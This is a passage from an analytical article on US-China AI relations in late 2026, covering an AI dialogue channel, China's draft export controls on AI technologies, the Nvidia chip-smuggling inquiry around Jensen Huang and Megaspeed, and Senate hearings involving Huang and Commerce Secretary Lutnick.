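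After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent based in one country damaged computer networks in the other and officials needed to establish quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

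The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements issued after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

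So far, the talks have produced a way to communicate and a principle that each side can interpret for itself. None of the reported agreements limits what either country may sell to or buy from the other. BIS introduced its restrictions on renting chips in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, a month after Beijing proposed its own export controls.

### China's proposed controls

On 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it wanted to control, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne,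 October 2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese developer might need a licence to install a closed model in a Malaysian bank's own data centre, but would not need one if the bank sent its questions to a computer in China. American law has long made much the same distinction. The draft would therefore encourage Chinese companies to serve foreign customers from China, which would use up chips they are short of.

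The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese models that anyone can already download should be unaffected. Future releases are less certain, because they would still go through licensing and officials could delay a model they considered sensitive. Such delays would reduce the influence China gains when foreign companies build products on its models.

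The list is still a draft, but until the ministry issues a final version, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). Registration would show Beijing who is exporting what, and Beijing could use that information to narrow the final list or to bargain with Washington.

### How Huang came to testify

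Jensen Huang declined Warren's invitation in June without much consequence, because only she was pressing him to come. In November, Sen. Tim Scott also called on him to testify. News reports said that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*, the reports alleged that she was a Chinese spy, and the FBI opened an investigation into the relationship. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November.

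The relationship matters to the inquiry because Megaspeed was buying very large quantities of Nvidia's hardware. Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for products covered by the controls on China, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). That is more than five times the value of the licensed chips Nvidia sold China in its best quarter of 2026. Investigators would want to know whether Nvidia checked this customer less carefully than others, and whether Nvidia's chief executive gave her confidential information. Nothing made public by early December showed that either had happened.

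Scott wrote to Huang and Commerce Secretary Lutnick on the day of the resignation. He asked both to appear on 3 December and warned that the committee would otherwise use "all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas". John Kennedy and Kevin Cramer, two other Republicans on the committee who are close to Trump, made similar demands. Warren had wanted the same two witnesses in June, but by November Scott, who as chairman can get a subpoena through the committee, wanted them too.

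Lutnick's name came up because of two Axios reports. One alleged that he had known about Huang's relationship and still approved sales of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The other said he was the only Cabinet member who had resisted Trump's attempts to stop more advanced chips from reaching Chinese AI companies through other countries. A White House official replied that Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick and praised his record on trade and investment.

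If the second report is accurate, it could explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule instead of BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department. In June, Feith and Warren blamed the administration as a whole for weak enforcement, but the report would suggest that the problem may have been partly a dispute within it. Senators would need internal records or sworn testimony to find out.

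Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 22 November and announced it the next day, 11 days after he had resigned. Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. Mollman and Feldman, citing Huang's testimony, reported that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials give the board assurances about Huang's return. The White House was helping Huang return while federal officials were investigating whether Nvidia's chips had been diverted, and senators had good reason to ask about that. However, these contacts do not show that the administration interfered with any investigation.

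On 1 December Reuters reported that Nvidia had received subpoenas in criminal smuggling cases. Its source said investigators were treating the company as a witness, not the focus of the cases. Prosecutors wanted information for the Super Micro case and for a separate inquiry into Megaspeed. Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government's requests. Megaspeed denied ever being a customer of Super Micro or using its products, and said it would keep assisting law enforcement.

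The same day, House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. He told them he did not think he had disclosed sensitive information to Alice Huang. Tim Teter, Nvidia's chief legal officer, separately answered questions for about ten hours, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

### The hearing of 3 December

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing, which lasted nearly four hours. In June, Scott had spent most of his opening statement on mortgages and small businesses. This time, although he called the inquiry a search for facts and not a witch hunt, he began by telling Huang that national security had been jeopardised and still was. He asked who had known about it and when. He also demanded that Nvidia preserve every relevant document, according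 to the transcript Hendrix published.

Early in the questioning, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In June, Warren had said that Huang denied there was any evidence of diversion. Huang made that denial in May 2025, ten months before prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

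Warren now accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors. His admission shows that his earlier statement was badly wrong, or had become so, but it was a lie only if he knew it was false when he made it. Internal warnings, customer records or Nvidia's inspection results could show whether he knew, which is probably why Scott wanted the documents. Huang already had reason to be careful in 2025, because journalists and researchers had been describing the smuggling trade for some time.

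Warren had also complained in June about his claim that the Chinese military did not want American chips. The specialists who wrote to congressional leaders that month said restricted American semiconductors had turned up in Chinese military systems. This is evidence against the claim, although it does not show how much the military depends on American chips.

Huang conceded less about Nvidia's own responsibility. He said the company had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He had "great confidence" that its customers did not send chips to China, and he did not believe Megaspeed had done so, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also said he had never had any indication that Alice Huang might be linked to China's security service.

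Huang's two positions can both be true, because a later buyer may divert the chips, as allegedly happened with Super Micro's servers. But this defence is weak if Nvidia does not know who its customers' customers are. It also fits Megaspeed poorly, because Megaspeed is itself an Nvidia cloud partner. Huang believes the chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed did not go to China, but that does not explain where they went.

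Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, adding that as far as he knew, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. This seems odd given the reported subpoenas, though prosecutors could have sent those to the company without contacting him. Warren contrasted his answer with Trump's statement that the government had confirmed it had no evidence of unlawful conduct. She wanted to know how officials could have confirmed this if they had not questioned the people involved.

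Her question was fair, and it would have been useful to ask the Justice Department, because a witness knows which investigators have spoken to him but not what they have learned from bank records, shipping documents or other people. Trump may have meant only that Nvidia had not broken the law. If he meant that nobody had, he was wrong, since Sun had already pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case.

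During his questioning, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the year before to get him to abandon the GAIN AI Act. He asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. If Nvidia has dropped its opposition, Congress will find it easier to pass the new bills. Nvidia would also lose little from a ban on Blackwell sales, because the administration had already forbidden them.

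Other Republicans were just as harsh. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Ricketts, one of the sponsors of the AI Overwatch Act, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. They could explain what they had learned about Megaspeed before they reinstated Huang, and whether any assurances from the administration influenced them. Huang could not fully answer those questions because the board decided while he was out of office.

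### Lutnick and the subpoena

Scott had asked both Huang and Lutnick to come on 3 December, but Lutnick did not join Huang that day. He was also not expected at a hearing planned for 10 December. On 2 December, after a Republican chairman threatened to subpoena Lutnick, the White House said he would testify about Nvidia and the controls on chips for China.

After senators finished questioning Huang, Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, said Lutnick had indicated within roughly the past day that he would not attend. Tillis said he was responding with two more "holds" on Commerce Department nominees, meaning that he would object to quick votes to confirm them. He then moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear on 17 December. The committee approved the motion by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted.

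Lutnick had written on X earlier that day that he would attend the public hearing on the 17th. If he does not, the committee can use the subpoena to order him to appear. If he still refuses, the Senate could go to court or hold him in contempt, although such disputes with Cabinet members often last months.

Lutnick can answer some questions that Huang could not, including the one Feith raised in June about Blackwell chips that Chinese subsidiaries may have bought abroad. Senators can also ask him under oath whether he knew about Huang's relationship when he approved sales, and whether he resisted a crackdown on chips passing through other countries. Congress might vote on the defence bill before the hearing on 17 December, since its leaders were preparing to release the text almost two weeks earlier.
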